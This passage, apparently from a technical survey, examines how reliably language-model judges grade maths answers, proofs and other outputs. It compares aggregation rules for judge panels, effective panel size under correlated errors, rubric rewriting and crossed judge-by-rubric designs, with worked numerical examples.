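Results are more mixed for school maths. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four AI judges mark 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students under a step-by-step rubric. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the same mark as the expert on 37.9% of the answers and was off by two or more points on 26.3%. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, was off by two or more points on 48.7%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two humans gave the same mark on 82% and never differed by two or more points.

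Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the human marker's by at least two points on 64 answers. In 26 of them, the two disagreed about how serious an error was. The judge often gave partial credit for work that followed from a miscalculation, while the human marker followed the rubric and gave none. In another 20, the human penalised a gap in the logic, such as a missing condition, more heavily than the judge did. The judge misread the other 18, which skipped steps or had an unusual layout.

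Here the human markers were stricter than the judge. Many exams give credit for correct work after an arithmetic slip, so the judge may have been applying a reasonable convention from elsewhere. In the proof course, the assistants were more forgiving than their judge, so experts do not share a single standard that a judge could learn once and apply everywhere.

The same judges did better on 224 solutions that language models wrote for the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more points on 12.8% of these, compared with 28.7% of the students' answers. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of human errors. The model-written solutions may also have been easier to mark, for instance if more of them were completely right. Either way, a judge checked on one kind of writer needs to be checked again before it marks another kind.

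A judge can also score a proof too generously after finding its error. Gonzalez and colleagues report that when judges wrote a critique as well as a score, the critiques often identified serious flaws in proofs that still got a passing or generous score. In one case from their main test, the task was to construct a function that belongs to one class of functions and to no other class in the same family. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote that the proposed function failed for a range of the other classes, but gave the proof 0.5 for establishing part of the claim.

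GPT-5.2 Pro also gave credit to replies that contained no proof, which is harder to defend than giving half marks for half a result. When a model timed out, its reply sometimes consisted of the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these replies 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for "including the correct problem context and formatting".

In the main test, judges gave the score first and then explained it. They may therefore have been justifying a score they had already chosen, and an error mentioned in an explanation may not have affected the score. A judge asked to write the critique first can use it when scoring, but may not do so.

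### What decides the direction

Part of the answer is simple arithmetic. As the formula from Lee and colleagues implies, a judge's two kinds of error cancel out at one particular true rate. If the judge passes a share $a$ of the bad answers and fails a share $b$ of the good ones, its reported pass rate is too high whenever the true pass rate is below

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

and too low whenever the true rate is above it.

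For GPT-5.2 Pro under the expert rubric, $a$ is 0.38 and $b$ is about 0.09, so the threshold is about 81%. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, which is below the threshold, so the judge looked lenient. If 95% of the proofs had been sound and its error rates had stayed the same, it would have looked strict. Llama's threshold is about 97%, so it would look lenient on almost any set. The fire-safety judge failed 15% of the answers that the humans accepted and passed about 3% of those they rejected. Its threshold is about 18%, so it would look strict on almost any set.

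This may explain some of the differences between fields in *QEDBENCH*. Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts' in combinatorics, where many of the proofs were poor. In complex analysis, where most were good, Grok 4's average was 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept implicit steps in standard calculations, while the AI judges require them to be written out. This is plausible, and a shortage of bad proofs alone wouldn't make a judge's errors so large. But the benchmark had few complex analysis problems. They made up only 6 of the 214 problems that the team could confidently classify by whether their solutions were available online.

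The mix of answers can't explain why one judge passes three-quarters of the bad proofs and another passes 3% of the bad fire-safety answers. Any explanation is tentative because the judges and tasks differ in many ways, but most of the cases fit the idea that judges are strict about omissions they can see and lenient about mistakes they would have to discover. A judge with an instructor's solution or an official reply can easily see what the answer leaves out. It has to know the subject or do some checking to notice a non-existent article, a false lemma or an unstated assumption.

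A judge can miss an omission that no one has pointed out to it, as happened with a graph theory problem. The task was to construct the dual of a network drawn on a plane, which roughly means swapping the regions of the drawing for points. An expert gave all five models' proofs 0.5 because none used the assumption that the network is connected, which the construction requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, gave one of the proofs 0.9 and praised its structure. By contrast, the judge in the proof course noticed missing steps that the course's human graders considered harmless.

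This explanation doesn't cover the Polish exam, where GPT-4o had a correct legal analysis and still gave 28 points for the wrong provisions. A reference answer may help more when the judge has one narrow question to settle than when it marks a long document on eight broad criteria. It seems to help little with competition proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had eight judges assess the same proofs with and without a correct solution. No judge's accuracy changed by more than 5 percentage points, and the team found no significant difference. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the solution made the judges stricter, because they could have caught more bad proofs while also rejecting more good ones.

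A mistake in the question can also make judges too strict or too lenient. Two of the *QEDBENCH* problems required proofs of false statements. One was an "if and only if" claim about networks that holds in only one direction. When a model pointed this out and gave a counterexample, DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as valid but scored the answer 0.75 because the task was to prove the claim. The other false statement was in algebra. Nearly all the judges gave 0.9 to proofs of it that relied on invented properties, while the experts gave those proofs little or no credit. The judges seem to have missed that the statement was false.

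### Writing down what may be left out

The obvious way to give a judge the experts' conventions is to put them in the rubric. Dekoninck and colleagues did this for their collection of 5,062 proofs, which language models had written for competition problems. Their 13 human graders, former competitors at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, had to mark each proof correct or incorrect and helped write the grading rules.

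Under the rules, a proof was correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in ordinary competition marking. A correct proof could therefore lose a point for an easily fixed calculation slip, a missed edge case that is easy to settle, or a skipped step that follows with little work. But a proof was incorrect if it called a step trivial when the reason wasn't immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, or extended a pattern without proving it. A proof could cite a theorem if a reader could quickly find it online, for example in a Wikipedia article.

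These rules give the expert's answer for both arguments about whole numbers. One omits a factorisation that takes little work to derive, while the other makes a claim about primes by extending a pattern without proof.

The rules are also stricter about skipped steps than mathematicians are with one another. If a professor skips a line, readers usually assume that the professor could supply it. The models had been instructed not to skip steps, so graders had to assume that a model which called a step trivial couldn't derive it. This makes sense because models sometimes state a correct result they can't derive.

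About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so clearer rules wouldn't have resolved them. The team gave the AI judges similar rules and tested the judges on 292 proofs. GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3% of these, or 90.8% when its label was the majority of five votes.

Written rules aren't enough to make a weak judge accurate. With the same rules, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on only 61.4% of the proofs. A judge that rejected every proof would have matched 64%, since 36% of the proofs were correct. Dekoninck and colleagues didn't run the judges without the rules, so it's unclear how much of GPT-5's agreement came from the rules and how much from its ability at maths.

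Another remedy is to keep the rubric unchanged and have a second judge review each rejection. The first judge names the missing step, and the second decides whether the omission is a real fault or a pedantic complaint, overturning the rejection if the step follows easily from what is already written. This takes less work than trying to list every acceptable omission in advance, but the second judge can excuse real gaps.

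Suppose the fire-safety judge marks 1,000 answers. By the human ratings, it wrongly rejects 108 and rightly rejects 271. Suppose a second judge overturns 80% of the wrong rejections and 10% of the right ones. This restores about 86 good answers and lets in 27 bad ones:

| | Before the second check | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 612 | 698 |
| Bad answers accepted | 9 | 36 |
| Reported pass rate | 62.1% | 73.4% |

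The reported rate is now much closer to the humans' 72.0%, but the number of bad answers accepted has quadrupled. An evaluator who checked only the overall rate would miss this increase.

A capable second judge makes this risk worse in one respect, because it can fill gaps that the model that wrote the answer could not. It could easily add "assume the network is connected" to the graph theory proofs, but the experts marked those proofs down because the models had not identified that assumption as necessary. The second judge should therefore check whether the answer itself contains what is needed to fill the gap. Because the second judge reviews only rejections, it can only raise the pass rate, which would make a judge like Llama 4 Maverick worse.

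### When the expert should yield to the definition

Experts, whose labels have served as the standard so far, also depart from their own rubrics. One *QEDBENCH* problem required a symmetrical diagram of overlapping polygons that is known to be impossible beyond a certain number of polygons. An expert wrote of one model's attempt that "the solution is wrong" but gave it 0.75, a score meant for a nearly accurate proof with one isolated mistake. Another attempt got 0.5 with the comment that it shouldn't count as a proof but deserved points because the problem was so hard. A judge that followed the rubric and gave both attempts 0 would look too harsh by comparison.

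Rewarding a good try at a hard problem is reasonable in a classroom, but it is a mistake in a test of whether a proof is correct, where the judge should follow the definition. The same applies to counting behaviours. If a researcher wants to know how often models display a calculation, "She starts with 48 pens" doesn't count because no calculation is written there, even if every maths teacher would accept it as a good enough explanation.

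When a definition is only a stand-in for an expert's judgment, the expert's judgment should take priority if the two disagree. A rubric for "correct proofs" that fails a sound proof over a routine omission is measuring something other than correctness. The same rubric could be fine under a different name, such as "fully written-out proofs". The name matters because most readers see only the reported rate and its label. If 30% of a model's answers show a calculation, a headline that the model "reasons in 30% of its answers" overstates what was measured.

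To find out which kind of disagreement they have, evaluators can ask the expert whether each answer meets the rubric as written and whether the expert would accept it. If the expert and the judge disagree about whether an answer meets the rubric, either the judge has made a mistake or the wording is unclear. If they agree about that, but the expert would accept an answer that fails the rubric or reject one that meets it, the judge has applied the rubric correctly and the definition may need to change. In *QEDBENCH*, the experts gave a single score under a single rubric, so a disagreement with the judge could be of either kind.

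## What several judges add and what their shared errors take away

An evaluator can have a panel of several judges score the same outputs independently, then combine their verdicts into one result with an aggregation rule. The choice of rule can change a reported rate as much as the wording of the rubric does. How much a panel improves accuracy depends mainly on how often its members make the same mistakes.

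### How the rule sets the strictness

Evaluators usually combine numerical scores by taking the mean. Suppose three judges give an essay 480, 600 and 630 points. The mean is 570 and the median is 600. If a judge that scores 120 points higher replaces the first one, the mean rises by 40 points and the median stays at 600. Every judge's severity therefore affects the mean, while how far a single extreme judge is from the others does not affect the median.

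Yes/no verdicts from several judges are usually combined by majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the answers, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%.

A weighted vote gives more influence to more accurate judges. If the judges are independent and each judge's accuracy is the same on both labels, the best weight for a judge with accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% judge can outvote five 60% judges.

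Requiring a unanimous vote, or only one vote, changes how strict the panel is. Suppose three independent judges look for a behaviour that 5% of answers show. Each detects it in 80% of the answers that show it and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| Rule for flagging an answer | False-flag rate | Detection rate | Reported rate (true rate 5%) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 80% | 13.5% | 30% |
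| All three must flag it | 0.1% | 51.2% | 2.7% | 96% |
| At least two must flag it | 2.8% | 89.6% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Any one may flag it | 27.1% | 99.2% | 30.7% | 16% |

The reported rate ranges from 2.7% to 30.7%, even though the judges, the rubric and the answers are the same in every row. Requiring unanimity reduces both false flags and correct detections, much as a stricter rubric does. Majority rule produces fewer false flags and more correct detections than a single judge, but only because these judges are usually right and err independently.

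The word "unanimous" is ambiguous unless the evaluator says which verdict needs full agreement. More answers pass if every judge must agree to flag a fault, and fewer pass if every judge must agree to approve an answer. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) requires unanimous approval for database queries written by language models, because a wrong query can corrupt later decisions unnoticed, while a rejected one only goes to a human reviewer. The study formed every possible committee from six open models. Small unanimous committees of strong models could accept fewer wrong queries and still pass many good ones, although the results depended heavily on which models were included.

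### When a majority is the wrong rule

Three independent judges that are each right only 40% of the time have a majority that is right 35% of the time.

Judges can be in this position for one kind of answer even when their overall accuracy is high. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a National University of Singapore study in which 14 models checked feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the wrong ones.

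Suppose three independent judges each accept 96% of correct outputs and 75% of wrong ones. By majority vote, they accept 84% of the wrong outputs, more than a single judge does. If one rejection is enough to block an output, they accept only 42% of the wrong outputs and still pass 88% of the correct ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that majority voting helped only marginally and proposes a rule that lets a minority of judges veto an output.

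Majority voting also works badly when judges have to search for faults. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had panels look for faulty steps in 200 long solutions to advanced maths problems. Judges often found different faults or attached the same fault to different steps. A majority vote on each step therefore found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, although 86% to 93% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Flagging every step that any judge flagged captured most of the benefit of having a panel.

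The system that Wang and colleagues built does more than count the judges' votes. Each judge first lists the faults it finds, giving the step, a description and the evidence for each. The judges then debate their lists, and a moderator that can't see the problem or the solution decides who speaks next and writes up the consensus. In a version that uses less compute, the moderator reads the solution together with all the lists and merges the lists in one pass.

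Three runs of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 82.3 after debating, compared with 69.3 for the best single run. These scores are balanced F1, which combines the share of faulty steps found with the share of sound steps not flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 working alone scored 73.7 and cost $79 for the whole set, while the three runs and their debate cost $12.

This seems to conflict with the small gains from repeat votes in the Qwen3 experiments by Yang and colleagues, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. A judge that chooses between two answers tends to make the same choice each time. A judge that searches a long solution may find a fault on one run and miss it on the next, so pooling the runs catches more faults.

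Debate added less than the headline gain. It scored higher than simply pooling every judge's flags in four of the six panels and lower in the other two. A panel also helped little when one member was far ahead of the others. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, and a panel of five strong models that included it scored 84.4. Without GPT-5.4, the other four together scored 81.7, which was 8 points above the best of them alone.

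The choice of moderator also affects the score. With the judges' original lists unchanged, switching the moderator moved the results of two panels of open models by 2.6 and 3.7 points under debate and by more than 6 points under the cheaper version.

### How many judges a panel is worth

The gains from averaging shrink when judges make the same errors. Suppose $n$ judges score an output, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has the same correlation $r$. The sum of the errors contains $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

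$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

With $m$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r$ = .5, three judges count as 3/2 = 1.5 independent ones, and nine count as 1.8. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, which is 2 here, and never exceeds it.

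The formula assumes equal variances, equal correlations and an unweighted average. Real panels only approximate these conditions. The correlation must be between the judges' errors, because good judges' scores should correlate anyway when they follow the quality of the same outputs. The effective number describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

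The formula also leaves out any error that all the judges share on average. If every judge marks too low by an average of $b$ points, then

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

and adding judges reduces only the second term. Take a shared bias of 40 points, individual errors with a standard deviation of 60 and a correlation of .5. One judge has a typical error of 72 points, three have 63, and an unlimited number have 58. Even if the individual errors were independent, the panel's error could never fall below 40.

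The judges in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) shared a bias of this kind. Three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored models' diagnoses and reasoning without seeing which model had written them. The final score, the mean of the three, was still consistently stricter than panels of human experts because all three judges were too strict by comparison. The team therefore calibrated the mean on 300 expert scores.

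Correlation also weakens the voting rules. Three judges would have a correlation of .5 if, for instance, they shared a single verdict, right or wrong, on half of the answers and judged the other half independently. The error rates from the earlier example would then change as follows.

| Rule | False flags, independent | False flags, correlated | Detections, independent | Detections, correlated |
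|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 5.1% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 6.4% | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 18.6% | 99.2% | 89.6% |

Every figure moves towards a single judge's 10% and 80%. Requiring unanimity worsens most on false flags, with a rate about 50 times higher than if the judges were independent. Adding more judges of this kind would never bring that rate below 5%.

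Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, their unanimous verdicts are right 98% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from the correlated judges are right 86% of the time.

### How much real judges' errors overlap

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed the large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much. The result supports mixing families to dilute one model's preferences, but it doesn't measure how many independent opinions the panel contained.

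*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the shared errors of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common answer.

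The judges' errors had an average correlation of .391. By the formula, nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × .391) = 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could count as more than about 2.6. The first five provided 90% of what all nine did.

All nine judges were right on 29% of the pairs, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the thousand pairs. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

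Kohli also compared the panel with its most accurate member on four test sets:

| Test set | Task | Panel majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | The same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | Which of two explanations fits a story | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | Which of two answers is better | 92.7% | 95.5% |

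This is consistent with Verga and colleagues' finding, because a panel can beat a particular large judge and still lose to its own best member. But an evaluator needs expert labels to identify that member, and the best judge on MNLI may not be the best elsewhere. A panel may therefore still be a sensible choice for someone who has no labels.

Part of the correlation between the judges' errors comes from ambiguous questions. Kohli chose a third of the sentence pairs from those on which people disagreed most, and any judge that picks the second most popular reading counts as wrong. Human answers are also correlated under this measure, and ten randomly drawn human labels counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the test set. That is still about twice the effective number for the nine judges. The judges' effective number rose only to 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people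 agreed, so ambiguity explains little of the difference between people and judges.

Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. The correlation between judges' errors was about .44 for the two OpenAI judges and for the two Meta judges, compared with an average of .39 for judges from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different companies, with the highest, .60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard pairs. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

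Kohli cites 2025 work by Kim, Garg and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* summarises that work as showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. If this continues, newer judges will be more accurate but less useful as checks on one another.

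A panel more than three times as large did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 judges the same three kinds of sentence task that Kohli used. By the measure based on right and wrong answers, they counted as 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes.

Li and colleagues argue that the answer depends on what the panel is for. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, an evaluator may want the panel to reproduce this split, not only pick the most popular label. They therefore compared the judges' votes with random samples of human labels. On this measure, the 32 judges did as well as about 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three test sets. That was 94% to 96% of what an unlimited number of similar judges would achieve.

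Their results also suggest a better way to choose a small panel than taking the most accurate judges. The team started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with others from the pool. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and made more varied errors. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The accuracy gains are small, but they show that a weaker judge can improve a panel more than another strong one with the same weaknesses as the rest.

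A judge that works differently from the others may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The team took the 84 errors that Jev was most confident about on rating-scale criteria and looked at three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected from how often each judge gave that wrong answer on similar items.

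Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because the human raters disagreed about most of the items. But the median verdict of Jev and the LLM judges never gave a statistically significant improvement over the most accurate of them. On all seven rating-scale test sets, the judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

### Weighting votes when judges are alike

If some judges are near-copies of one another, a better rule might give their agreement less weight. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) develops such a rule. An August 2026 Amazon Science article, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, explains the work for a wider audience.

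The method uses an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe interacting magnets. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and let $y$ be the true label. The probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h^{(y)}_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} W^{(y)}_{jk} J_j J_k\Bigr)$$

where $h^{(y)}_j$ measures how readily judge $j$ votes yes and $W^{(y)}_{jk}$ measures how strongly judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote yes together. If every $W$ is zero, the judges are independent and the best rule is an ordinary weighted vote. If the judges influence the outcome in pairs but in the same way for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights corrected for the overlap. If the pattern of agreement depends on the true label, the rule also has to consider which pairs of judges agree.

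The pattern of votes across judges can reveal the correct label even when neither a single vote nor the majority does. In an extreme case, each judge votes yes half the time, whatever the truth. On true positives, nearly all the judges vote the same way, sometimes yes and sometimes no, while on true negatives they split evenly. Anyone who knows this pattern can recover the label by checking whether the judges agree.

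The method learns only from the judges' votes. It starts with an estimated probability for each label, uses these probabilities to estimate the judges' tendencies, then uses the tendencies to improve the probabilities, and repeats the last two steps. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it with ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, using human or benchmark labels only to check the results.

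| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Best Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Whether a summary is factually correct | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

Amazon Science describes the improvement over the weighted vote as 9% to 14%, which is a relative gain equal to 6.9 to 9.8 percentage points. On summaries, most of the improvement over a simple majority came from ordinary weighting, which can correct for judges that answer yes too often. On the other two tasks, ordinary weighting did almost nothing, and nearly all the improvement came from modelling the overlap between judges.

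Kohli is more pessimistic and concludes that no weighting scheme can raise a panel worth about two independent votes to three. In those experiments, neither weighting judges by accuracy nor using a classic method for estimating each rater's error rates closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

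Kohli's experiments support the narrower conclusion that the effective number limits what a plain average can achieve. A rule that uses patterns of agreement can sometimes do better, as the extreme case shows. The two papers also used different tasks and methods, so their results are compatible. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their method mainly with other voting rules, and Kohli's results show that a single good judge can be harder to beat.

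The Ising model can give less weight to a group of similar judges when others disagree with them, but without labels it can't detect an error that the whole panel shares.

### Making judges agree

Disagreement within a panel can also point to unclear wording in the rubric. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether fixing that wording brings judges closer to human experts. The panel had three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the experiment took 129,770 requests.

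They first split each rubric into clauses and had the judges apply every clause to a set of practice items. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. They gave it the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human scores. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, under the same instructions. This separates the effect of choosing disputed clauses from the effect of rewriting any clause.

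Rewriting the disputed clauses succeeded mainly on SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had scored for qualities such as coherence and relevance. Agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from .577 to .646, an increase of .069 with a 95% interval of .046 to .092. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses instead left alpha at .572. The judges had read the disputed clauses differently, and the new wording made their readings more uniform.

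The judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. Han and Kim measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order the same items. The difference was −.007, with an interval from −.037 to .021. A small gain or loss is possible, but there is no sign that the judges moved towards the experts nearly as much as they moved towards one another.

A likely reason is that the rewriting model could not know how the experts read each clause. Suppose a clause asks for "relevant" summaries, and some judges take this to mean that a summary covers every main point, while others think it means including nothing unnecessary. A rewrite can remove the disagreement by settling on either reading, but if the experts meant the other one, all the judges will now be wrong in the same way. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and then using a small number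 of human labels or the experts' own instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

On the other two test sets, medical conversations from HealthBench and replies in everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards the team had set in advance. The HealthBench result is weak evidence against the method, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items. Across all three sets, agreement with humans was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

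Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the model that rewrote the clauses, which may have made it easier for them to interpret its wording the same way. The Claude judges already agreed with one another more than the three small judges from different companies did. But the Claude judges were also larger on average, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in agreement is due to family.

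The aggregation rule can affect even this kind of check. On SummEval's five-point scale, at least three of the five judges gave the same score in only 974 of 1,280 cases. The majority score in those cases had a tau of .550 with the experts, compared with .501 for the mean score across all cases. The majority rule looks better partly because it skips the cases on which the judges were most divided.

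### Unanimous panels in a working product

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 AI judges to look for faulty responses, such as missed signs of distress, false claims or excessive praise. Each judge has a rubric for one kind of failure, and analysts review the responses it flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed this system. A second model reviewed 140,000 flags from six months of use and failed to confirm 94% of them.

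The team made three changes, in a different combination for each evaluator:

- **Repeated runs:** Most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and flag a response only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most responses need little more than one run.
- **Choice of judge:** Each evaluator uses whichever of three models worked best for its rubric, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4.
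- **Softer rubrics:** Many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous, or to dominate the response, before it counts. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three praising phrases in a short span. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must be obvious on a first reading and crowd out the teaching.

The team tested the original and revised evaluators on 2,482 invented but realistic cases. The number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were right rose from 0.6% (24 flags) to 48.9% (43 flags). The revised evaluators also caught all 570 responses in a second set, which the team had designed to contain severe and obvious failures.

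Unanimous panels can explain only part of this improvement. The team changed the runs, the judges and the rubrics together and didn't test every combination, so the effect of each change is unknown. The available evidence suggests that the rubrics mattered most. Five evaluators still use a single run, so a panel can't explain why one of them, for reading level, went from flagging 11.28% of cases to none.

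In an early trial, the team kept the rubrics fixed and ran three evaluators three times each instead of once. Flags fell by about 40% on average. If the same reduction had applied to all 4,002 flags without removing any correct ones, precision would have reached only 1.0%. Rohlfs and colleagues say their records also point to the rubric changes as the main cause.

Correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Requiring more runs to agree can't explain the increase, because with the same judge and rubric it can only remove flags. The team had also added tougher wording to nine rubrics for the failures it cared about most, and some evaluators had changed models. For example, the evaluator for mathematical errors had caught 73.3% of its severe cases with one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but caught all of them with GPT-5.4, even though five runs now had to agree.

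The checking method also changed. For the original flags, the team used fixed rules to dismiss common kinds of false alarm and had people assess the rest, whereas people checked all 88 of the later flags. The rules may have dismissed some correct flags, in which case precision improved less than it seems. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results, so they could perform worse on new cases.

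Some false alarms also survived the unanimity rule. The evaluator for incomplete responses used five runs of GPT-5.4, and all five agreed on each of its 20 remaining flags. People inspected these flags and found that all 20 were false alarms.

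## Which conclusions survive a change of judge or rubric

A panel's combined score still depends on which judges are in the panel. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment with four model families, changing the panel's membership altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families.

In triangulation, the evaluator draws a conclusion separately from each judge and each rubric, then checks whether it is the same each time. This tests whether the finding depends on one way of measuring it, but it doesn't produce a better score.

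### A crossed design, step by step

In a crossed design, every judge scores every output under every rubric. The evaluator generates the outputs once and stores them, because new outputs would add variation of their own. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) used this design for pairs of answers, with five judges, both answer orders and three rubrics, so each pair received 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 judgements. Under the standard rubric, the judge chooses the better answer. Under the strict rubric, any material error is grounds for rejection. Under the third, the judge must check facts and instructions before choosing.

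The evaluator then calculates a result for each combination of judge and rubric, called a cell, and keeps every result. In an invented example, two systems each answer 1,000 maths questions, and three judges count the answers that contain a computed step. The loose rubric counts an intermediate value as a computed step, while the strict one requires the calculation itself.

| Judge | Rubric | System A | System B | A's lead (points) |
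|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loose | 62% | 54% | 8 |
| 1 | Strict | 31% | 25% | 6 |
| 2 | Loose | 74% | 63% | 11 |
| 2 | Strict | 40% | 33% | 7 |
| 3 | Loose | 55% | 49% | 6 |
| 3 | Strict | 18% | 21% | −3 |

Depending on the judge and rubric, system A shows a step in 18% to 74% of its answers, so no absolute rate holds across them. The size of the gap between the systems also varies. The ranking is more stable, with A ahead in five of the table's six cells. Evaluators may also want to know the direction of an effect, such as whether an instruction to be brief reduces the number of steps. If system B were system A with that instruction, the table would show a reduction in five of the six cells.

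Whether an intervention raises or lowers a model's scores is often easier to confirm than a ranking of different models, because the same model is scored with and without the intervention, so a judge's bias for or against the model's style largely cancels out. The conclusion can still be wrong if the intervention changes something else that affects the judge's scores.

A fair report of the example would say that A led by 6 to 11 points in five cells and trailed by 3 under judge 3 with the strict rubric. The margin of error in that cell is about 3.5 points, so the result doesn't show that B is ahead, but it makes a 6-point lead for A unlikely. Reporting only the average lead of 5.8 points would hide this. The next step is to read the answers that judge 3 scored differently from the other judges. The six cells are also not six independent experiments, because they share the same answers. If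 A produced an unusually good batch by chance, its scores would be higher in every cell.

It helps to decide beforehand how much agreement between judges is enough. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, set such a rule for choosing between two models that coach dental-hygiene students. A preference counted as supported only if every locally run judge that had passed an earlier screening, and at least one commercial judge, found a clear difference in the same direction. In addition, no judge could find the opposite. One model led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and metric, but no metric met the rule, so the team called its choice a "lean".

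### Summarising the cells

With more than two systems, evaluators often summarise agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

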